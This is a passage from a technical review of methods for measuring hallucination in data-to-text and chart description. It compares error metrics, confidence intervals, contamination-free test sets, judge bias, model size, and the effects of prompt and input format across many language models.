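The model trained on filtered data had the lowest hallucination rate but wrote the shortest sentences. For one table, it wrote only that Wayne R. Dynes is a professor, although the table also gave his date of birth and described him as a historian and encyclopedist. The third network removed most of the hallucinations without losing content, so choosing by hallucination rate alone would mean choosing the wrong model for many purposes. The percentages are rough because the labeller found only about 60% of the words people had marked as hallucinated.

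Some measures count errors and omissions together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) uses one of these, the slot error rate, for restaurant descriptions. A slot is one fact in the input.

```
Slot error rate = (missing + added + wrong + repeated facts) / slots in the input
```

If the museum's four yearly figures are the slots, a text that correctly reports only the 2023 figure has a slot error rate of 75%. This rate is reasonable if the text should express every fact, but not if it is a summary. It also doesn't distinguish a model that omits facts from one that invents them.

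A separate coverage score is more informative for tasks that involve selecting facts. Song and colleagues added one to check that their models had not become more faithful by leaving facts out. In one comparison, a model trained on restaurant descriptions made few errors in some simpler domains, but covered much less of the data than the same model trained on WebNLG.

A model may also leave out only the kinds of statement it tends to get wrong. Huang and colleagues examined this in 30 captions from each system on each set of charts. They divided the number of errors by the number of sentences that attempted the relevant kind of statement. On VisText, UniChart described the size or steadiness of a change in only four sentences and got two of them wrong. Those two errors are a tiny share of all its sentences but half of its attempts at this kind of statement. The 50% rate is very uncertain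 with so few attempts, but the example shows that a low error count doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at making such statements.

### Severity

A simple count gives every error the same weight. In the museum text, reporting 57,200 visitors instead of 52,700 counts as much as saying that attendance rose every year when it had just fallen. A manager deciding whether to extend the opening hours would probably care far more about the wrong trend.

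One remedy is to weight the errors. *Not All Errors are Equal* (2022) follows a convention from machine translation and subtracts 5 points for a severe error and 1 for a minor one. A text with one severe error therefore scores worse than a text with four minor ones. If a severe error subtracted only 3 points, the order would reverse. An error is severe here if it changes the meaning, which an entailment model tests in both directions. Strictly applied, this test would make almost any wrong number severe, whether it is off by one or by ten thousand.

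Zhou and colleagues instead grade each error by its effect on the answer. Out of 100 points, a minor error costs 3, a major one 12 and a critical one 25, and a critical error also caps the total at 60. Several false claims with the same cause count as one error. To compare this system with a flat penalty of 8 points per hallucinated claim, they asked financial experts to choose between pairs of answers. On randomly chosen pairs, the two systems agreed with the experts about equally often (73.3% for the graded system and 71.3% for the flat penalty). On pairs where the graded system's penalties for false claims changed which answer ranked higher, it agreed with the experts 66.1% of the time and the flat penalty 54.7%. Grading errors by severity therefore seems to help in close cases, though merging related errors may explain part of the gain.

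How heavily an error should count depends on what the reader will do with the text, so severity weights suit a particular use better than a general comparison. Reporting the number of errors at each severity level lets readers apply their own weights.

### Confidence intervals

A rate measured on 100 inputs would be somewhat different on another 100. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate this interval, imitates collecting new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

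1. Draw 100 inputs at random from the 100 for each task. Return each input after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every input drawn, take the model's whole output, with all its errors and tokens.
3. Calculate the rate from these 500 outputs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them give the 95% confidence interval.

The second step draws all the sentences of a text together, because drawing them singly would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow when errors cluster. *evalci* (2026), a program library for comparing language models, also draws whole groups when items are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups could make the estimated uncertainty three times too small.

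GPT-4V's 775 sentences about Pew charts had an error rate of 18%. The margin of error is 2.7 percentage points either way if each sentence is treated as independent. It would be 7.6 points if the 100 captions were all the same length and the sentences in each caption were either all right or all wrong. The real margin probably lies in between.

To compare two models, a researcher should draw the same inputs for both and calculate the difference each time. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because the same items tend to be hard for different models, so part of the random variation cancels out. Llama 2 and Mistral differed by 4.4 points in the share of outputs with an error. If their results were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −0.2 to 9.0 points. This barely includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. A paired interval would probably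 be narrower.

The bootstrap is unreliable for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often. If a checker finds no errors in 20 outputs, every bootstrap sample also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For proportions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula that still works near 0% and 100%. Here the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

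All these intervals reflect only the variation that comes from which inputs were chosen. Running the same model several times on the same items measures a different kind of variation, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains. The intervals also leave out mistakes by the annotators or the judge. In every model's texts, GPT-4 marked more errors than the crowdworkers did, and a larger test set would not remove that difference.

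## How models compare

Two models can have different hallucination rates because one is more faithful or because the study treated them differently. To rule out the second explanation, a study has to give both models the same inputs and prompt, obtain texts of similar length, and score them all with the same judge and the same unit.

The same prompt can suit one model better than another. Eida and colleagues used one prompt to ask four models for statements about tables. When they asked for code to check those statements, they gave the Llama models longer instructions, because these models otherwise made more programming mistakes. Length is also hard to control. In *ChartFI*, Wang and colleagues found that models wrote very brief chart descriptions unless told otherwise, so they asked every model for at least 150 words, though one model may still write far more than another.

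### Test data that models have already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test set. The model can then repeat memorized text, so its score overstates how well it would do on new data. Most older test sets use Wikipedia tables, which are in the training data of nearly every language model.

To avoid this problem, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025), in *FreshTab*, describe a program that builds a new test set each month:

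1. It searches Wikidata for Wikipedia pages that are newer than a chosen date or describe events after it.
2. It takes one table from each page, cleans it, and discards tables that are very small or mostly empty.
3. It selects tables to give a chosen mix of subjects.

Researchers tested six open models on two new sets of tables from February to May 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data, and compared the results with those on LoTNLG, an older set of Wikipedia tables mostly about sport. The first new set had 100 tables with the same mix of subjects as LoTNLG. The second had 200 tables divided equally between sport, politics, culture and other subjects. Comparing LoTNLG with the first new set shows the effect of new data, and comparing the two new sets shows the effect of the subjects.

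Each model wrote five one-sentence claims per table. The prompt assigned the kind of claim, such as a count or a ranking, in one version of the experiment and let the model choose it in the other. TAPEX, a model trained to decide whether a table supports a statement, then scored the claims. The table gives the percentage of claims TAPEX accepted when the prompt assigned the kind, for the four models that people also evaluated.

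| Model | Old tables | New tables, same subjects | New tables, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.4 | 82.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 84.6 | 80.8 | 75.2 |

When the subjects stayed the same, none of the six models did significantly worse on new tables than on old ones. The larger declines appeared only when the subjects changed as well. Some of these declines are partly due to formatting failures, because TAPEX counts an empty answer as wrong. DeepSeek left 1% of its answers empty on the old tables and 7% on the equal mix. Without the empty answers, its decline would be about half as large.

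People found fewer errors in claims about the new tables. In 1,000 claims from each set, 250 per model, they marked 539 errors for the old tables, 444 for the new tables with the same subjects, and 480 for the equal mix. Onderková and colleagues attribute the difference partly to simpler claims. On old tables, the models wrote sentences that require counting, such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", while on new ones they more often wrote sentences that only require a lookup, such as "France is in qualifying group D".

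TAPEX's scores and the human judgements also differed on which subject was hardest. TAPEX mostly gave its best scores to claims about sport when the prompt assigned the kind of claim. In the equal mix, people found the largest share of wrong or misleading claims in sport for three of the four models, though each model had only 55 sport claims. Overall, TAPEX's scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the human judgements, compared with 0.53 for Llama 3.3 as a judge.

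*FreshTab* therefore provides little evidence that contamination had inflated these models' faithfulness scores. It does not rule this out, because the models may have attempted harder claims about familiar tables, which would hide any advantage in accuracy. The tables also do not stay new for long, since models released in 2026 may have seen the ones from spring 2025.

### The Quintd-1 test in 2026

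Kasner and Dušek's Quintd-1 collection, built from newly downloaded data, was also a response to contamination. In 2026, Song and colleagues used its 500 test inputs to evaluate GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. GPT-5.1 marked the errors. The table gives errors per output, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health statistics |
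|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Averaged over the five domains, the smallest Qwen3 model made 2.31 errors per output, the middle one 1.32 and the largest 1.02. A second judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, found more errors but ranked the three models in the same order.

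Weather was the hardest domain for all three Qwen3 models, though GPT-4.1 made more errors about phones than about weather. A weather input lists temperature, wind, cloud and rain at several times on each of five days, and the model has to turn this into a short forecast. In one published example, a small model trained by Song and colleagues correctly gave 7.77 °C for 3 January in the town of Goulding, then gave 7.46 °C for "the following day". In the data, 7.46 °C is the temperature at 18:00 on 3 January, so the model had apparently moved to the next row instead of the next day.

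The better models rarely contradicted the shorter inputs. All of GPT-4.1's errors about Wikidata entities, and nearly all of its errors about ice hockey, were statements that could not be confirmed from the data.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2024 error counts for GPT-3.5 and the three 7B models. The inputs come from the same collection, but crowdworkers and GPT-4 marked the 2024 texts, and different evaluators find different numbers of errors even in the same text. Models have very probably improved since 2024, but measuring by how much would require GPT-5.1 to mark the older texts too.

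### Fine-tuning and distillation

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned each Qwen3 model on about 40,000 pairs of triples and texts from WebNLG, none of which came from the five test domains. They then used distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from texts written by a larger one (the teacher).

Each domain had only 100 inputs for generating training data, so the researchers expanded these to between 2,000 and 65,000 per domain by leaving out parts of an input, changing its values or swapping values between inputs. The 32B teacher wrote a text for each input, and the 1.7B student trained on the resulting pairs. The table shows errors per output for the fine-tuned models and for a student of the fine-tuned teacher.

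| Model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health statistics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 1.7B | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 | 4.66 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 5.21 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 1.53 |
| Fine-tuned 32B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Distilled 1.7B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 1.17 |

Fine-tuning reduced the largest model's errors by 40% and doubled the smallest model's. The increase came mainly from the smallest model's weather texts, which grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767. Its weather errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2, but that fall is probably misleading. The lengths varied enormously, which suggests that some texts ran on far too long. The judge was instructed to count repeated content as one error, so a text that repeats itself gets longer without gaining many errors.

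Distillation roughly halved the 1.7B model's errors. Whether the distilled model is better than GPT-4.1 depends on how the five domains are combined. GPT-4.1's domain figures average 0.57 errors (a summary elsewhere in the study gives 0.68), well below the distilled model's 1.17. But Song and colleagues rank the models by a normalised average, which gives every domain equal influence:

```
normalised score = (model's errors − lowest errors) / (highest errors − lowest errors)
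```

They calculate this for each domain, using the lowest and highest error counts of any system in the study, and average the five results. The distilled model ranks higher than GPT-4.1 because its score is lower, at 0.10 compared with 0.13. It made nearly six times as many weather errors as GPT-4.1, but the fine-tuned 1.7B model's 16.66 errors widen the weather scale so much that this difference barely affects the scores. Without the 1.7B model, the distilled model scores about 0.22 and GPT-4.1 about 0.20, so GPT-4.1 ranks higher.

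The choice of average also affects whether real or artificial training inputs appear to work better. Song and colleagues collected 500 real inputs per domain to compare the two. The student trained on artificial inputs has the better normalised score, 0.10 against 0.20, but the student trained on real inputs is slightly better by the plain average, with 1.07 errors per output against 1.17.

The distilled models did not reduce their errors by leaving information out. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rated from 1 to 5 how much of the important content each text covered. Both rated the distilled models higher overall than the untrained and fine-tuned models of the same size, and close to the teacher.

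Three researchers annotated 240 of the texts by hand. Averaged over the domains, they found 1.98 errors per text from the original 1.7B model, 0.77 from the distilled models and 0.79 from the large ones. This supports the claim that distillation helps a small model, but it is weaker evidence that the small model matches the large one. The researchers chose many of the inputs because GPT-5.1 had found errors in the large model's texts, which makes the large model look worse than it would on typical inputs. They also chose the best distilled version for each domain using its results on the same test set.

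### Faithfulness scores for charts

Wang and colleagues compared seven vision-language models on the 896 scientific charts in *ChartFI*. All seven received the same prompt and ran with settings that minimise randomness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged how faithful their descriptions were.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 | 0.304 |
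| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.864 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.735 | 0.254 |

The most faithful models also had the highest coverage, so they did not gain their lead by leaving out important content. Even a model that scores 0.95 for faithfulness would make several mistakes in a long description. In a description with 60 claims, GPT-5.4 would get about three wrong and Llama-4-Scout about 16.

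Models often matched a colour to the wrong category in charts with several variables. They also misread bar heights and line positions, especially in charts without printed values. One misreading could produce a wrong trend, comparison or maximum. Some descriptions added inaccurate or irrelevant explanations from the chart's field of research.

The study's newest models date from the first half of 2026, so its scores are not evidence about the GPT-6 models that appear in some related tests.

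### Judges from the same family

A judge model may favour a related model by giving higher scores to text that resembles its own, or by misreading a chart in the same way and accepting the resulting error. The second problem can arise even if the judge cannot identify which model wrote the text.

In *ChartFI*, the judge and the second-ranked model, Gemini-3-Flash, both belong to Google's Gemini family. GPT-5.4 still came first, but its lead over Gemini-3-Flash is only 0.3 percentage points, so even a slight bias towards Gemini could have changed the size of that lead. The gap between Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain by bias. If Gemini-3-Flash made as many errors as Claude, in about 13% of claims, the judge would have had to miss three in five of them while detecting Claude's at the normal rate. When Wang and colleagues tested this method of judging on texts by several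 models, it missed 12% of errors.

The same concern applies to GPT-4.1's results on Quintd-1, since only GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, judged its texts. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the open models but not GPT-4.1, so no second judge confirms the gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.

Judges do not always favour their own text. Onderková and colleagues compared several judges with human annotators and found no sign that Llama 3.3 favoured its own claims, but GPT-4V favoured its own corrections in the CHOCOLATE study. Researchers therefore have to compare each judge with human judgements separately for each model it scores. A judge can rank most texts correctly, and so have a high overall correlation with people, but still score one model's texts too high.

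### Whether larger models are more faithful

Studies of model size seem to contradict each other. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) compared 12 fine-tuned models from five families and concluded that larger models wrote more readable and informative text but might be less faithful.

The title of a later study from the same group sounds like a stronger version of this claim. But Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, found that inconsistency mostly falls as models grow. "Exponentially" refers to the shape of the curve:

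```
inconsistency = C × e^(βx) + D
```

Here *x* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* is the level that remains however large the model gets, and *C* is the part that a larger model can remove. Where the curve fitted well, β was between −1.8 and −0.6, so the removable part halves with every 0.4 to 1.2 billion parameters added. At four billion parameters, less than a tenth of it is left, so making the model larger should make little difference.

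The evidence for this exact shape is limited. Mahapatra and colleagues used three families of older models, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, with five to eight sizes in each. They fitted a three-parameter curve to those few points, and for BLOOM the curve often failed their goodness-of-fit test.

Results from 2026 show that faithfulness improves with model size well beyond four billion parameters. Qwen3's average fell from 1.32 errors at 8B to 1.02 at 32B. In Eida and colleagues' study of quantified statements, the checking programs accepted 48.7% of the statements written by Llama 3.1 8B and 71.3% of those by the 70B version. For GPT-OSS, the share rose from 87.3% at 20B to 93.8% at 120B.

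Different metrics probably explain much of the conflict between the 2024 and 2025 studies. Both used the same five datasets and included OPT and BLOOM. The 2024 study used BLEU, PARENT and four other general measures of text quality. The 2025 study used four metrics trained to detect factual inconsistency, though nobody checked the texts by hand.

How a model chooses words may matter too. In the 2025 study, inconsistency fell with model size when the models picked words partly at random. When they always chose the most probable words, inconsistency sometimes rose with size on two datasets, restaurant descriptions and dialogue about video games. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most probable words may reinforce errors in the training texts, or that large models may learn such narrow datasets too closely.

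Among Song and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which always chose the most probable word, larger models still made fewer errors, with the average falling from 4.66 at 1.7B parameters to 0.61 at 32B. These models had learned from WebNLG, whose texts closely match their triples. Fine-tuning on less accurate references could have a different effect, because a larger model may be better at learning to add unsupported facts. Mahapatra and Garain's results are consistent with this, since their smaller models did better than their larger ones when the references differed from the data.

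Task difficulty may explain why the 2025 curve levels off so early. The datasets behind it have short outputs, averaging 14 to 34 words where the study reports a length. Qwen3's errors per output also stopped falling early on short inputs.

| Domain | Average input, in tokens | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 122 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
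| Weather | 3,294 | 3.37 | 2.53 |
| Health statistics | 3,742 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The larger model made fewer errors only in the three domains with long inputs. Gemini-2.5-Pro detected small improvements in the other two, so performance there may be flat rather than worse. A test with only short inputs could therefore miss the benefit of size beyond a few billion parameters, because the remaining differences appear only on harder tasks.

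Model size is a poor guide to accuracy when the models come from different families. GPT-OSS 20B was more accurate than the older Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than three times as large. Part of that lead may come from the kinds of statement it wrote. GPT-OSS 20B used on average 75% of the five types that Eida and colleagues looked for, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 70B, and relied heavily on statements about "all" rows. Using fewer types cannot explain much of the lead of GPT-OSS 120B, which used 96% of them and was the most accurate of the four models.

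A larger model in the same family does not always make fewer errors. On the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 found 4.98 errors per text from Gemma 3 27B and 4.66 from Gemma 3 1B, although the larger model made far fewer errors in the other four domains.

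## How prompts and inputs change the result

A hallucination rate depends on the prompt, the form of the data and the judge that marks the errors, as well as on the model. To test whether a new prompt makes a model more faithful, researchers have to keep the data and the judge fixed. Even then, the judge may be stricter with the texts from one prompt than with those from the other.

### Preparing the data

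The open models made errors in most of their texts, even though the Quintd-1 prompt included an instruction not to "add any extra information". Kasner and Dušek found that adding units and removing irrelevant fields improved the texts, but they judged this by reading outputs and did not measure each change separately.

If the data did not include units, the models filled them in, usually correctly for temperatures. But a wind speed of 8 could be in metres per second or kilometres per hour. Fields with readable names, such as "homeTeam", needed no further explanation.

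An example in the prompt can introduce errors. Kasner and Dušek had no room for a full example, so they tried adding only an example text, without its data. The models then used names from the example when they described unrelated data.

Kasner and Dušek also found that bugs in their own software had cut some inputs short and put some prompts in the wrong template. Such bugs are easy to miss because a model can write fluent text from half a table. Researchers who missed them would blame the model for the resulting errors.

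### Asking for a certain length

Wang and colleagues set a 150-word minimum in *ChartFI*, which makes the models easier to compare but also changes what the faithfulness score measures.

A model can report all four of the museum's attendance figures in about 30 words. To reach 150, it has to add something. It could compare more pairs of years, which requires arithmetic and allows more errors. It could suggest causes that are not in the data. Or it could repeat correct facts, which raises the share of correct claims without making the text more useful. ChartFI's charts contain far more information than the museum's table, so a model has less need for padding, but the score still measures accuracy when the model has to write at length. A user who asks only for a caption will probably get a shorter text with a different error rate.

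The length rule also affects ChartFI's coverage score. That score combines the share of the reference's points that a description reports with the share of the description's points that match the reference. A longer description tends to report more of the reference's points, but it may also contain more points that don't match the reference.

A request for brevity can make a prompt look more faithful than it is. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares prompts for answering questions from retrieved documents. A prompt that produced concise answers scored 0.161 higher for faithfulness than another prompt. Adjusting statistically for answer length reduced the gap to 0.109, so about a third of the advantage was due to length. A researcher who wants to know whether the prompt makes each claim more reliable needs the adjusted figure, though a developer may not care about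 the distinction if short answers are good enough.

### Asking for faithfulness or reasoning

Explicitly asking a model to be faithful does not always help. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests summaries of texts that conflict with what models learned in alignment training. Adding an instruction to be faithful improved Llama 3.1 8B's result by 6.7 percentage points on misinformation topics but lowered its overall result by 2.1 points.

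Asking a small model to work through a chart before describing it also has mixed effects. Qu and Zhang (2026), in *From Data to Insights*, compared three ways of getting a chart summary from four small vision-language models:

- *direct*: the model writes the summary immediately;
- *outline*: the model first lists the chart's key information and trends;
- *program*: a model converts the chart into structured data, another model writes a program that calculates totals, minima and maxima, and the summarising model receives the results along with the chart.

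The table shows scores from AlignScore, a trained measure of factual consistency. Higher scores are better. Qu and Zhang give no overall outline results for LLaVA.

| Model | Pew: direct | Pew: outline | Pew: program | VisText: direct | VisText: outline | VisText: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 23.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 23.6 | 17.1 | 36.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
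| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.6 | – | 30.0 | 7.5 | – | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.9 | 33.2 | 30.9 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

On the Pew charts, the program method raised InternVL's score by more than half and cut DeepSeek's by a third. InternVL ranked third of the four models with direct prompting and first with the program method, so a study that used only one prompt could have picked the wrong model as best. The program method also changes more than the prompt, because InternVL read most of the charts for all four models and a larger model wrote the programs. The other three models therefore worked mostly from InternVL's reading of the chart, while InternVL worked mostly from its own.

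Many current models have a thinking mode that turns on reasoning. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests the same models with and without it in artificial worlds whose facts are fully known. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on questions that required only careful reading, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Opus 4.6's error rates moved in the same directions, from 3.7% to 1.7% and from 20.1% to 25.2%. For charts, *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that thinking helped with questions that need calculation but sometimes hurt when the model only had to extract information. The two studies' results differ on simple reading. Both tested answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about descriptions.

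Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model is less informative. The study of quantified statements by Eida and colleagues compared two reasoning versions of GPT-OSS with two ordinary versions of Llama, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the families. The reasoning models also sometimes ran out of tokens before writing any statements, and the results exclude those tables.

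### The same game in three formats

The format of the data can matter far more than the choice of model. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave two models the play-by-play records of 30 basketball games, each with more than 450 plays, in three formats. The first is the original log, which describes each play in a phrase, such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The second is a table with one row per play and separate columns for the player, action, distance and score. The third is JSON, which stores the same details as the table but repeats every field name for each play.

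One of the researchers marked 3,312 errors in the 180 summaries. The table gives errors per 100 words, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Format | Length in tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 13,000 | 7.05 (6.51–7.59) | 6.04 (5.71–6.37) |
| Rows | 28,000 | 3.20 (2.84–3.57) | 2.92 (2.71–3.14) |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 (1.93–2.41) | 2.14 (1.85–2.42) |

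Giving the models JSON instead of the log reduced the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen, although the JSON was more than five times as long. Qwen was significantly more faithful than Llama only when they worked from the log, so the input format can affect whether a test finds a difference between models.

Part of the improvement probably comes from added information. The log abbreviates first names, so a model has to work out who "L. James" is. The structured versions give full names and label each team's score and the outcome of each shot. Sundararajan and colleagues also adapted the wording of the prompt to each format, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes. A second annotator checked only nine summaries. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the errors, and their disagreements are too small to explain a threefold difference.

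Formats that contain the same information differ much less. The evidence comes from answering questions about tables:

- *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compares HTML with Markdown, a simpler format that does not preserve merged cells or several levels of headings. Using Markdown changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +4.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set.
- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports better results with HTML for seven of 11 systems, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.
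- *TABQAWORLD* (2026) finds JSON slightly better than Markdown overall. Repeating the column names helped models look up values but hurt calculations across several rows.

Rewriting a log as labelled fields is likely to help, but the choice between two table formats is worth testing on the model being used.

### Giving a model the chart, its data or both

*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026) compared giving models a chart's image, its data or both, using 102 charts. The supporting material varied by source and included data tables, captions and structured descriptions for screen readers. Each model labelled its own claims as direct, derived or speculative. A program then checked whether each number in the direct claims was within 2% or 0.5, whichever was larger, of some value in the source. Only 76 of the charts had material that allowed this check.

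The table shows the change in the share of matching numbers, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Adding the supporting material to the image | Adding the image to the supporting material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 (0.1 to 9.2) | +0.4 (−3.9 to 4.7) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.7 (−3.8 to 6.9) | −4.8 (−9.0 to −1.1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | +6.6 (1.1 to 12.3) | −0.2 (−4.9 to 4.9) |

The supporting material helped GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout. Adding the image to it helped none of the models and made Gemini less accurate. Similarly, when Ho and colleagues had models check claims, six of the 12 did better with a table alone than with a table and a chart of the same data.

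The number check is lenient and would accept the museum text with swapped years, because every figure in it appears in the table. The input can also change which claims a model labels as direct, so the check does not always cover the same kinds of claim.

In *MatplotAlt* (2025), adding a data table made GPT-4 Turbo's chart descriptions more accurate. But when the prompt included an automatically generated description with a mistake in it, the model tended to repeat the mistake, even when it could have used the table or image to correct it.

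### Data that contradict what a model knows

A model may misreport data because it remembers something different from its training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested how often this happens. They built on the GEM test that gave Lady Gaga Barack Obama's birth year, but used less famous facts:

1. They took questions and answers about local subjects that native speakers had written from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages. A language model turned each pair into triples.
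2. Another model labelled each name or value by type, such as person, place or date.
3. They used these types to make counterfactual versions, as in the GEM test, and fictional versions with invented names and values.

This produced 2,847 inputs with one to nine triples each: 1,023 factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional. Nine open-weight models described every input in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. Each model wrote 11,388 texts. Reasoning was off for eight models and low for the ninth, where it cannot be turned off.

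Kimi K3, a language model from a different family, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. In the table, "matching" means the text is in the same language as the source facts, and "other" means a Slovak text about Czech facts or the reverse.

| Models | English | Matching | Other | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (about 120B) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
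| Small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |
| All | 4.87 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 3.46 |

The small models' faithfulness score of 1.43 in Upper Sorbian mostly reflects their inability to write the language. The judge had to give a 1 to any text that was in the wrong language or left the triples unchanged. Across all nine models, Kimi reported such problems, or extreme repetition, in 36.2% of the Upper Sorbian texts and 0.1% of the English ones. It reported unsupported information in only 1.5% of the Upper Sorbian texts, against 3.1% of the English ones. The 1.5% may be too low because the judge checked the language before the content, but it is not evidence that the models invented more in Upper Sorbian.

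False data made very little difference to the scores. On the 912 inputs that exist in all three versions, the texts averaged 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. The gap between factual and counterfactual data was 0.049 points, equivalent to one text in 20 losing a single point. The 95% interval for this gap excludes zero, so the difference in Kimi's scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

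Individual texts show that a model's knowledge can conflict with the data it is given. The counterfactual data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born.

The average effect may be small partly because the models often had not learned the real facts, and so had no memorized facts that could mislead them. When asked whether an input was factual, counterfactual or fictional, the two large models were right 52% and 54% of the time. The small ones were right 33% to 36% of the time, about the same as guessing. The effect could be larger for famous facts, such as a celebrity's birth year.

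Kochelka and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an extra paragraph in the prompt. It told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it or add a disclaimer. The average score fell by 0.012, and 47.5% of the texts were identical to the originals. Seven of the nine models' scores changed by at most 0.033. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188 and that of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, rose by 0.121, so these changes partly cancelled out in the average. The largest changes in score came from the formatting of Upper Sorbian texts, not from how the models handled false data.

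### When the judge's bias looks like a property of the models

Kochelka and colleagues originally used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which gave a counterfactual penalty of 0.177 points, more than three times the penalty with Kimi. Both judges scored the same texts, so the extra 0.128 points must come from the judges. With DeepSeek alone, the study would have seemed to show that models are noticeably less faithful to counterfactual data.

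To choose between the judges, the researchers scored 648 texts themselves. They used 540 to improve the judge's instructions and held back 108 to test the result. The table shows weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 texts | Kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same score as people, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
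| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Claude Opus 5's scores agreed best with human scores, but the model was too expensive to use on more than 100,000 texts, so the researchers chose Kimi. DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on the held-out texts, probably because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to suit DeepSeek on the other 540. On those 540, its scores were within one point of the human scores 81% of the time, which could easily have seemed good enough.

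As in comparisons between models, high overall agreement can hide a bias towards one condition. If a judge is equally generous to factual and counterfactual texts, its generosity cancels out when the two averages are compared. If it is more generous to one of them, the difference in generosity becomes part of the result:

```
bias = judge's average − people's average, on the same texts

measured difference = real difference + (bias on B − bias on A)
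```

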